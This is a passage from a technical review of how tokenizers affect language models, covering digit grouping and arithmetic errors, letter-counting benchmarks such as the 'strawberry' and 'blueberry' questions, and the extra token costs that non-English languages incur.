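GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples repeated the problem with commas before giving the answer, the model did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less, so the model seems to need the inputs in the better grouping.

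The effect persisted in later versions of GPT-3.5. It was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers presume is a smaller model. More training and parameters may help a model compensate for an awkward grouping of digits.

### Do other families make the same error?

If the tokenizer causes the fourth-digit error, the error should be common only in models that group digits from the left. When each digit is its own token, an extra digit in the answer doesn't move any token boundary relative to the place values. When digits are grouped from the right, the extra digit only lengthens the first group or starts a new one in front of it. Learned chunks can also cause errors, but these should be less regular because the boundaries vary from number to number.

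Buckley compared the accuracy of different companies' models with a test based on Singh and Strouse's. Each model received 300 addition problems using random numbers between 1,000,000 and 999,999,999.

| Model | Number tokens | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Learned chunks | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | From the left | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | From the left | 68% | 98% |
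| GPT-4 | From the left | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | From the left (uncertain) | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | From the left | 94% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | From the right | 99% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From the right | 100% | Not tested |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50.3% in Buckley's test, almost exactly the score expected from the fourth-digit error. With numbers chosen this way, about half the answers have more digits than either input. If the model solved 8.25% of those and 93.8% of the others, as in Singh and Strouse's experiment, it would score 51%.

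Llama 3 70B groups digits the same way but can't have failed as consistently on sums whose answers are longer than the inputs. To reach 68%, it must have solved about a third of them even if it solved every other sum. So the same grouping doesn't produce the same failure rate in every model.

The two Claude 3 models did very well without commas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 100% on numbers of 18 to 20 digits, compared with 89.7% for GPT-4o. One would expect this from grouping digits from the right, but as with glitch tokens, new training could also explain the improvement over Claude 2.1.

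The test also lacks a model known to tokenize numbers as single digits. Commas can't improve token alignment in such a model, so any gain from adding them would need another explanation. If Gemini 1.5 Pro did use single-digit tokens, its eight-point gain would need one too.

Buckley measured only whether answers were right, while Singh and Strouse located the errors but tested only OpenAI's models. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the fourth-digit error appears in Llama 3 but not in Qwen or Mistral 7B, though it would be easy to run. The best evidence from models other than OpenAI's is the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, which regrouped Llama 3.1's tokens directly, without adding commas, and nearly doubled its accuracy.

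### A carrying error that models share

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compared where errors occur across model families, but it studied carrying. The models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which split numbers into single digits, and Llama 3 8B.

To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a single-digit model has to determine whether the middle column will produce a carry. The middle digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so this depends on the units. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are. Mistral and Gemma usually got the first digit right in sums like this but often got it wrong when the middle digits added up to 9, apparently because they took only the next column into account.

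Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so the researchers gave it six-digit numbers, such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016. In this sum, a carry starts in the tens column, passes through the hundreds and crosses into the first token of the answer. Llama 3's accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of that token. It did not drop this way when the carry started in the hundreds column, right next to that digit.

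Baeumel and colleagues also argue that this habit of looking one digit ahead predicts the models' overall accuracy. They calculate that it would get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, the sum is 9 one time in ten, and guessing in those cases gives an overall accuracy of 95%, so Gemma did better than the rule predicts. The tests with specific kinds of carry are more convincing, though each used only 100 sums.

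Missed carries aren't specific to one tokenizer, since models with different number tokens make them, but the tokenizer affects where they occur. A model with single-digit tokens can miss a carry at any digit, while Llama 3 is most at risk at the boundary between tokens, where GPT-3.5 was also most prone to off-by-one errors. Having Mistral 7B check Llama 3's addition could catch some missed carries, but both models have trouble with the same long carries.

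### Training the same model with different number tokens

These comparisons don't show which scheme a developer should choose, because the models also differ in many other ways. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models with 0.9 billion parameters, using tokens of one, two or three digits. Single digits gave the best results on whole-number addition, decimal addition and multiplication, with a large advantage on problems outside the training range. The gap was smaller in larger models, but longer tokens never clearly outperformed single digits.

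A vocabulary with three-digit tokens also makes a model slightly larger, which could distort a comparison with single-digit tokens. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* adjusted the number of layers to keep the parameter counts roughly equal, and single-digit tokens again did best on simple arithmetic.

Baeumel and colleagues proposed a reason in 2026. To answer 347 + 231 with a single token, a model has to choose 578 from 1,000 possibilities in one step. With single-digit tokens, it chooses from ten possibilities three times. A random guess is equally likely to be right either way, but the training signal differs. A model that uses single-digit tokens learns from each digit separately. If a model predicts 579 as one token, the training signal doesn't distinguish the two correct digits from the wrong one.

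To test this, they trained very small models on three-digit addition and varied the tokens for the problem and the answer independently. They also reversed the digits, so that the models wrote the units first and didn't need to anticipate carries. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best models of each kind.

| Tokens in the problem | Tokens in the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
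| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

The researchers conclude that how the answer is split into tokens causes the difference, because models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably regardless of how the problem was split. The accuracies in the table support this less clearly, since among models that wrote whole numbers, receiving the problem as single digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%. How the problem is split therefore seems to matter too.

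How the answer was split into tokens had its clearest effect on the models' internal states. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from each model's internal state just before it began to write. The classifiers could find all three digits by the last layer in models that wrote the whole answer at once, but only the first digit to be written in models that wrote one digit at a time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with digits in the normal order, later digits became partly readable because they were now needed to predict carries.

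Larger models may differ less internally. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, both in models with single-digit tokens and in models with multi-digit tokens. The 2026 paper, which shares several authors, describes the same finding differently, as three such pathways in models with multi-digit tokens but only one in models with single-digit tokens.

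Training can outweigh the choice of tokens. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, compared two small models that both split numbers into single digits. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved 90% of three-digit problems, while SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which is over three times as large, solved none. Trouble with the answer format might partly explain the score of zero, but the tokenizer can't explain a gap that large between models that split numbers the same way.

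Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 reported how the tested models split numbers, and 83 compared models that split them differently without mentioning it.

### Other ways to represent numbers

The xVal method replaces digit tokens with a single token for each number, whose embedding encodes the number's size. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that this discards the exact digits, which makes the method unsuitable for exact arithmetic. Another proposal, number token loss, keeps the tokens but changes the training objective to treat them as quantities.

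*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested three alternatives to BPE: controlled digit groups, special encodings for numbers, and byte-level models. None offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than BPE.

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) avoided the problem by building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B. A small trained component extracts the numbers from the model's internal state, ordinary code does the calculation, and another component passes the result back. The model scored 98% to 99% on a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, including multiplication. The tokenizer still mattered, because the calculator component worked well when numbers were aligned by their first digit, as Llama's tokenizer aligns them, but badly when they were aligned by their last.

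### Calculations that newer models still get wrong

Reddy and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B without tools on 336 calculations with numbers of up to eight digits. Multiplication was by far the hardest operation. In their statistical model of the results on differently formatted numbers, the odds of a correct answer were about 19 times lower for multiplication than for addition. Accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer. The test probably understates this decline, because the researchers had removed 109 calculations with very large numbers after every model failed them in a preliminary test.

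Unfamiliar number formats caused further errors. Many European countries write 922,436.38 as 922.436,38, and this format was the hardest when the models had to answer in the same style. GPT-4o's tokenizer groups the digits identically in both versions, so the grouping can't explain the difference. The researchers found that digit groups separated by full stops often occur in training data as internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. Showing the models two solved examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%.

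Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the four models to split numbers into single digits, did worst on formatted numbers. The training experiments would suggest the opposite. The researchers think that splitting numbers into many tokens may have contributed, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

Digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari or Thai, caused much larger losses. Average accuracy fell by 66% to 87% when the instructions stayed in English, even though the models could usually convert these digits to 0–9 when asked. Giving them a list that matched these digits to 0–9 helped the most. Accuracy was lower when each digit took more tokens, even after the researchers accounted for the script, so tokenization may be part of the problem. But digits in most of these scripts are also rare in training data, and this test can't fully separate the two causes.

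## Asking many models the same question: letter counting

People blame tokenizers most often for miscounting the letters in a word. Regrouping digits fixed similar-looking errors in arithmetic, but splitting words differently helps much less with counting letters. Models with the same tokenizer often perform very differently on the same questions, and in one experiment extra training removed nearly all of a model's errors on one letter without changing its tokenizer.

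### Why a model can count letters it never receives

GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into str|aw|berry if nothing comes before it, and "STRAWBERRY" into ST|RAW|B|ERRY. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list 16 versions of the word with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. These versions use more than 20 different tokens, and the model has to learn the spelling of each separately.

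*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) says that most models answer "2" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry" because they receive only a number for the word and so cannot reason about its spelling. This is a strong form of the usual explanation for miscounting.

That goes too far, as Boman (2026) shows in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* with a short proof. Let #ₐ(*s*) be the number of times the letter *a* occurs in a string *s*, and suppose the tokenizer cuts a word into the pieces *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Then

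#ₐ(s₁s₂…sₙ) = #ₐ(s₁) + #ₐ(s₂) + … + #ₐ(sₙ).

Each occurrence of the letter lies in exactly one piece, so adding up the pieces counts every occurrence once. GPT-4's cut gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 r's. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts the word as st|raw|berry, which gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. (The proof covers only basic characters such as the English letters. A letter like "é" takes up two bytes, and a tokenizer may put them in different tokens.)

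A vocabulary is finite, so a model could store the count of every letter in every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, a table covering 128,000 tokens and 26 letters would hold about 3.3 million small numbers, most of them zero, which is few compared with the model's 8 billion parameters. Boman doesn't claim that models learn such a table, and reports no experiments. The proof shows only that splitting a word into tokens preserves the information needed to count its letters. A model may still miscount because it never learned which letters a token contains, or because it adds the counts incorrectly.

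### Whether training teaches the counts

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's letter-counting errors without changing its tokenizer, which suggests that the tokenizer does not make counting impossible. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for the number of r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% wrong. After they fine-tuned it on the correct counts for a separate set of words, it got 0.74% of the original words wrong.

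Training on r also reduced errors on m from 11.77% to 1.60%. The model must have learned something more general than the number of r's in each token, or become better at using spelling information it already had. But errors on the letter a hardly changed, and it isn't clear why.

Fine-tuning worked less well on Llama 3. In *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024), it raised the model's accuracy at counting a given letter from 34.6% to 70.4% but lowered its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word from 57.8% to 35.0%. *StringLLM* (2024), which attributes models' poor understanding of strings to tokenization, also reports gains from fine-tuning, averaging 39 to 57 percentage points for three open models. Those models answered by writing programs, so they may have become better at programming rather than spelling.

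Rabe and colleagues tested the effect of missing spelling information more directly. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters with GPT-4's vocabulary, on the same text in the same order. One had ordinary embeddings, while the other's embeddings also encoded each token's first 16 bytes and their order. The spelling information raised letter-counting accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%. The ordinary model answered 2 when asked about "strawberry", and the model with spelling information answered 3.

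The lack of spelling information was therefore part of the problem, at least in models this small. But the model with that information still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong, and neither model could write a word backwards.

Larger models seem to encode more about spelling than their answers show. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models had to answer immediately. Base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and post-trained models scored about 40%. The Qwen and Gemma models each gave mostly the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word.

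The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the count from the models' internal states at the last token of the word. In most layers, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on words that were not in their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the count was harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layer also made the model's usual answer of 1 about 30% more probable.

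Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that spelling information survives tokenization, because a classifier trained on thousands of correct counts may do some of the counting itself. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the model had already computed the total.

### What makes a word hard to count

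Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the others made one in more than half. The models mainly miscounted letters that occur more than once, and they rarely listed letters that weren't in the word.

When a letter occurred exactly twice, the error rate was similar whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones. Rare words were no harder than common ones, although one would expect a model to know the spelling of common words better. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the counting itself.

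A much larger benchmark, released in August 2025, mostly supports this. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, with each length equally common. They wrote four kinds of question about them, which a program can mark automatically:

- how often a given letter occurs;
- how many distinct letters the string contains;
- where a given letter first occurs;
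- where it last occurs.

The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first.

| Model | Count a letter | Count distinct letters | Find first occurrence | Find last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
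| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

Counting a letter, as in the "strawberry" question, was the easiest of the four tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini share a tokenizer, as do the two Llama models, so the tokenizer can't explain why the larger Llama model was 19 points better at counting a letter, or why GPT-4o was 36 points better than GPT-4o-mini at finding the last occurrence.

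Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the word and its tokens. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases, and zero means no linear relationship. The table gives the average over the seven models for three tasks, followed by the figure for GPT-4o.

| Property | Count a letter | Find first occurrence | Find last occurrence |
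|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer itself | −0.31 / −0.34 | −0.31 / −0.17 | 0.07 / −0.13 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 / −0.10 | −0.19 / −0.14 | −0.19 / −0.18 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.06 | −0.04 / 0.02 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 / −0.08 | −0.16 / −0.16 | −0.13 / −0.19 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | Not applicable | −0.23 / −0.25 | −0.15 / −0.26 |

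When models counted a letter in a word, the true number of occurrences affected accuracy most, and the number of tokens hardly mattered. Guessing may explain part of this pattern. The models tended to undercount, and a model that answers 1 when uncertain will fail more often as the true count rises, however its tokenizer splits the word.

CharBench also can't show that tokenization is harmless. Every model in it uses BPE, so the correlations compare words that one tokenizer cuts into larger or smaller pieces. If hiding letters inside tokens lowers accuracy about equally for all words, the number of tokens won't correlate with accuracy even though tokenization is causing errors. Testing for this effect requires giving a model the letters separately.

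### Finding a letter by its position

Locating a letter requires more knowledge than counting it, because the model must also know the order of the letters in the token that contains it. Positions in CharBench start at 0, so the last r in "strawberry" is at position 8. If the tokenizer splits the word as st|raw|berry, a model can find this position by adding the lengths of the first two tokens (2 + 3) to the position of the last r within "berry" (3).

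CharBench gives the clearest sign of a tokenizer effect in its two position tasks, which ask where a letter first or last occurs in a word. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter correlated more strongly with accuracy than any other property in both tasks. The effect is less clear in the averages over all seven models, where the correct answer itself had a stronger correlation than token length in the first-occurrence task, and word length did in the last-occurrence task.

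Uzan and Pinter also checked whether pairs of models failed on the same questions, using the Jaccard similarity of their errors. The overlap was negligible for counting a letter but substantial for finding its last occurrence. They suggest that the position errors follow a more consistent pattern.

Much of that difference could come from the error rates alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B each got about 79% of the last-occurrence questions wrong, so their overlap would be about 0.66 even if their errors were independent. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on counting, independent errors would give an overlap of only 0.07. The high overlap on last-occurrence questions therefore isn't good evidence of a shared cause. The low overlap on counting is more informative, because Uzan and Pinter mention no exception for the two pairs of models that share a tokenizer.

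### Giving models one letter at a time

The effect of separating a word's letters varies between experiments. When Xu and Ma bypassed the tokenizers of open models and gave them the word as single-letter tokens, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, the same kind of change removed about a fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's counting errors.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024) found a much larger effect in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, written either unbroken or with separators between the letters. The table gives the model's accuracy on strings of 10 to 20 letters.

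| Format | Immediate answer | Answer after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Spaces between letters | 46.2% | 58.4% |
| Commas and spaces between letters | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Each letter in quotation marks, with commas | 50.7% | 96.8% |

These strings are quite unlike English words. A model's training data probably contains many examples of "berry" being spelled out or discussed, but hardly any of a random piece such as "abba" inside a string like these. The model is therefore more likely to lack the letter counts for the tokens, so separating the letters should help more than it does with English words. Counting step by step also requires the model to go through the letters individually, which is hard without information about their positions.

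But separating the letters can't explain the whole gain. With spaces between the letters, nearly every token already contains exactly one letter and perhaps a space, yet accuracy with reasoning was only 58.4%. The quotation marks add tokens and make the string look like a list in a computer program, and either could have helped.

A model can also separate the letters itself by writing them out before it counts. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o get "strawberry" right this way. In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o's accuracy approached 100% when it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o must therefore have been able to recover the spelling from the original tokens.

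### Strawberry and blueberry

By 2025, the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" was so well known that a correct answer was only weak evidence that a model could count letters. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year, people tried "blueberry" instead, and several reported that ChatGPT said it had three b's. One user asked repeatedly and wrote the word in different ways, including with its letters separated, but ChatGPT kept answering three.

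A blogger followed this up by asking ten models both questions through their APIs. The models were GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2. The blogger asked each model the "strawberry" question 100 times and the "blueberry" question 274 times, without any special instructions.

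Nine of the ten models got "strawberry" right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. Most models also had a perfect score on "blueberry", but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong, typically answering three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b made some mistakes too. If a model answers correctly 100 times out of 100, its error rate on that question is probably below 3%, but repeating the question doesn't measure its error rate on other words.

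GPT-5 Chat's answers suggest that it could spell "blueberry". In many of its correct replies, it first gave the count as three b's, then listed the letters, found two and corrected itself. In the wrong replies, it kept the count of three by inventing a third b or misspelling the word. It seems to have settled on a number before checking the letters.

### Is the tokenizer responsible?

OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, Mini and Nano use the o200k_base tokenizer, and its gpt-oss models use an extension of it that adds tokens for formatting conversations. All five therefore received the same tokens for the words of the question, yet only GPT-5 Chat failed often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other four can reason before they answer, but it shows that these tokens don't prevent a model from getting the right answer.

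The models with other tokenizers mostly succeeded on "blueberry", which alone would fit a fault in OpenAI's tokenizer. But the other OpenAI models also succeeded, so a fault in GPT-5 Chat's training is more likely. On letter counting in general, every model family that Fu and colleagues or Uzan and Pinter tested makes errors, so if tokenization causes these errors, the cause is something that BPE tokenizers have in common.

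The users' attempts to separate the letters of "blueberry" are an informal re-cutting test, and they are also evidence against the tokenizer being the cause. But adding separators changes the text as well as the tokens. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's system for choosing which model answers a question was malfunctioning at the time, so it isn't certain that GPT-5 Chat gave those answers. The blogger avoided this problem by calling the model directly, but did not try separating the letters.

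For ordinary English words, the tokenizer seems to directly cause only a small share of counting errors. Giving the model single letters removed between none and a fifth of the errors in the small open models tested, while fine-tuning removed 95% of GPT-4o's errors on the letter r. The indirect share may be larger, since a model that received letters would not have to learn the spelling of each token. Rabe and colleagues' experiment suggests that this matters in small models. Tokenization probably also matters more for random strings and for questions about position.

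It is harder to say how much training on famous examples has helped. Developers may well have added the "strawberry" question to their training data, and Rabe and colleagues give examples of recent models that fail on slight variations of it. GPT-5 Chat's results fit this. It always got "strawberry" right but often failed on "blueberry", perhaps because it had learned from "strawberry" that the answer to such questions is three. But most of the ten models got both words right, so memorising one answer can't be the main reason they succeeded. Two words are too few to distinguish memorised answers from an ability to count. A better test would compare "strawberry" with hundreds of less famous words of the same length and with the same number of repeated letters.

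## Measuring token counts: unequal costs across languages

A tokenizer can put users at a disadvantage without causing any wrong answers. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so users pay more in languages that take more tokens to express the same content. This difference in token counts is much easier to measure than a tokenizer's effect on arithmetic or letter counting, because the token count of a given text depends only on the tokenizer, not on the model's size or training.

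On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi needs 57% more tokens than English, and Odia, a major language of eastern India, needs five times as many as English. Most languages need more tokens than English on every tokenizer, but the gap varies so widely that a tokenizer that suits one language can be a bad choice for another.

### One sentence in two languages

Researchers use two measures. The token premium compares a text with its English translation, while tokens per word, also called fertility, describes one language by itself:

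premium = tokens in the text / tokens in its English translation

tokens per word = tokens in the text / words in the text

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) includes a short Marathi sentence, मी आज बाजारात जात आहे ("I am going to the market today"), which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into six tokens. The English translation is seven tokens. GPT-4's older tokenizer averages about one token per character in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi, so it would need about 20 tokens for the Marathi sentence.

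| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Marathi tokens | 6 | about 20 |
| Premium | 0.86 | about 2.9 |
| English tokens per word | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Marathi tokens per word | 1.2 | about 4 |

Comparing token counts on a single everyday sentence can be misleading. Across 2,009 professionally translated sentences from the FLORES-200 collection, GPT-4o's tokenizer produced 82% more tokens for Marathi than for English.

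The two measures can also disagree. In the example, Marathi has more tokens per word than English but fewer tokens in total, because it uses five words instead of seven. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides a language's tokens per word by the English figure and calls the result a premium. This method overstates the premium for languages with long words. On the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, it gives 2.26 for Zulu and 1.35 for Hausa. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted all the tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and got 1.62 for Zulu and 2.15 for Hausa. The two papers also used different texts, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the reversal.

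### Why some languages take more tokens

Part of the difference arises because each Devanagari character takes three bytes to store, while an ordinary English letter takes one. The Marathi sentence is 55 bytes long and the English one is 30, so a tokenizer without any merges would give Marathi a premium of 1.8.

A language with little text in a tokenizer's training sample gets few BPE merges, so its words stay split into small pieces. English is so common in most samples that merges reduce the English sentence from 30 tokens to 7. GPT-4's merges only reduce the Marathi sentence to about 20 tokens, while GPT-4o's reduce it to 6.

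In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) tested this by training small BPE tokenizers on the same total amount of text, with different proportions of English and French. With no French in the training text, the premium for French was about 1.8. With 25% French, it fell to 1.17. Raising the French share to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English token count by 3.8%.

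Competition for merges is not the only reason languages need different numbers of tokens. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) still found differences when it compared tokenizers that were each trained on a single language. Training the tokenizers on translations of the same text hardly narrowed the gaps, so differences in subject matter or text quality are not the main cause either. Translations also vary in length. In Serval's news texts, the French had 18% more characters than the English, which accounts for between a third and nearly two thirds of the extra tokens French needed, depending on the tokenizer.

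### From the first measurements to current tokenizers

Petrov and colleagues (2023) defined the premium and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia and colleagues showed that these differences led to unequal prices. They added 21 languages to an earlier comparison of costs in English and Japanese.

Serval repeated the measurement in September 2026, using professional translations of the same news articles. The table shows the premiums for some of the languages.

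| Language | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
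| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |

Across all 124 translations, the median token count was 1.69 to 2.15 times that of English, depending on the tokenizer. French therefore needs fewer tokens than most languages, but still at least 31% more than English.

Newer tokenizers have helped many languages but not all. Arimbur and colleagues found that Hindi's premium fell from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 with GPT-4o's. The premium for Santali, an Indian language with its own script, rose from 12.76 to 13.72.

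Serval, Câmara, and Arimbur and colleagues all work on tokenizers or models of their own, so they have an interest in showing that existing tokenizers are poor. But anyone can check their counts where a tokenizer is public.

### Do the same languages always lose?

Most languages take more tokens than English on every tokenizer, and small languages tend to take the most. The main exceptions come from tokenizers trained on a lot of text in another language. Chinese takes 5% fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's tokenizer. In Câmara's test, Portuguese took 36% fewer tokens than English with the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model.

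Using the Latin alphabet helps keep a language's token premium low but does not guarantee it. Churchill and Skiena found that among languages with few speakers, those in Latin script usually had low premiums, while those in other scripts had high ones. But in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest premium of the several languages compared with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Its many accents may be part of the reason.

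The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on the tokenizer. Somide reports that Amharic takes 8.97 tokens per word with GPT-5's tokenizer and 3.74 with Llama 4's. Odia takes more tokens with Llama 4's tokenizer. Rana and colleagues report 10.51 per word, compared with 6.26 for gpt-oss, which splits ordinary text exactly as GPT-5 does. Moving from GPT-5 to Llama 4 would therefore more than halve the token count in Amharic but raise it by about two thirds in Odia.

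A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee similar token counts across languages. N'Ko, a West African script, takes 8.6 to 8.9 times as many tokens per word as English with ten of the eleven tokenizers Somide tested, including Gemma 4's, which has 262,000 entries. Qwen3's tokenizer has only about 152,000 entries, but its ratio is lower, at 5.96, presumably because some of those entries cover N'Ko.

Very low counts need checking too. Churchill and Skiena report that Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2's tokenizer but less than half as many with multilingual BERT's. The second figure may be misleading, because multilingual BERT replaces text it can't represent with a marker for unknown text. Câmara found that Tucano's tokenizer does this to as much as half of a text in some scripts, and excluded those results.

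Some users can avoid high token counts by typing their language in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same text in native script and Latin letters for 12 South Asian languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version took 25% to 53% as many tokens as the native-script version. With GPT-4o's, the two versions took about the same number in most of the languages. With the latest tokenizers from Sarvam, an Indian company, the Latin version usually took more.

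Unequal cost depends more strictly on the tokenizer than any of the errors described so far. Models with the same tokenizer can have different glitch tokens, but they always produce the same token count for the same text. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models gave identical tokens for all 1,400 sentences that Arimbur and colleagues compared. A high count isn't an error in itself, but it becomes a failure when users can't afford the service or their text no longer fits in the context window.

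### What a premium costs

Arimbur and colleagues calculate the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer support service that uses GPT-4o to handle 100,000 chats, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs $200 and the output $400. The table converts their results from rupees and extends the calculation to Santali. The last column shows how much content fits in a 128,000-token context window, measured by its length in English.

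| Language | Premium | Tokens in a reply | Monthly bill | Content that fits, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 400 | $600 | 128,000 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 628 | $944 | 81,500 |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 728 | $1,089 | 70,300 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 2,004 | $3,004 | 25,500 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 5,488 | $8,232 | 9,300 |

Replies also take longer. At 50 tokens per second, the reply would take 8 seconds in English and 40 seconds in Odia.

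The calculation assumes that support chats have the same premiums as FLORES sentences. It also leaves out any fixed instructions the company writes in English, which would cost the same for every customer and shrink the relative gap. The choice of model can matter more than the premium. On DeepSeek's cheaper Flash model, the same service would cost about $216 in Marathi, much less than on GPT-4o in English, even though Marathi's premium on Flash is 3.00.

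In long conversations, the cost gap between languages can exceed the token premium. Serval simulated a program that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each turn and resends the whole history to the model. Google doubles Gemini 3.1 Pro's price per input token once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. With a premium of 1.41, the French conversation crosses this limit at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French request costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

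### Does a higher premium make answers worse?

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Serval cites a study by Lundin and colleagues in which more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages. Somide found no such relationship in GPT-4o's benchmark scores for 15 African languages, with a correlation of 0.04. GPT-4o averaged 59.3% in Amharic, which had by far the most tokens per word relative to English, but only 37.0% in Wolof, which its tokenizer splits much less.

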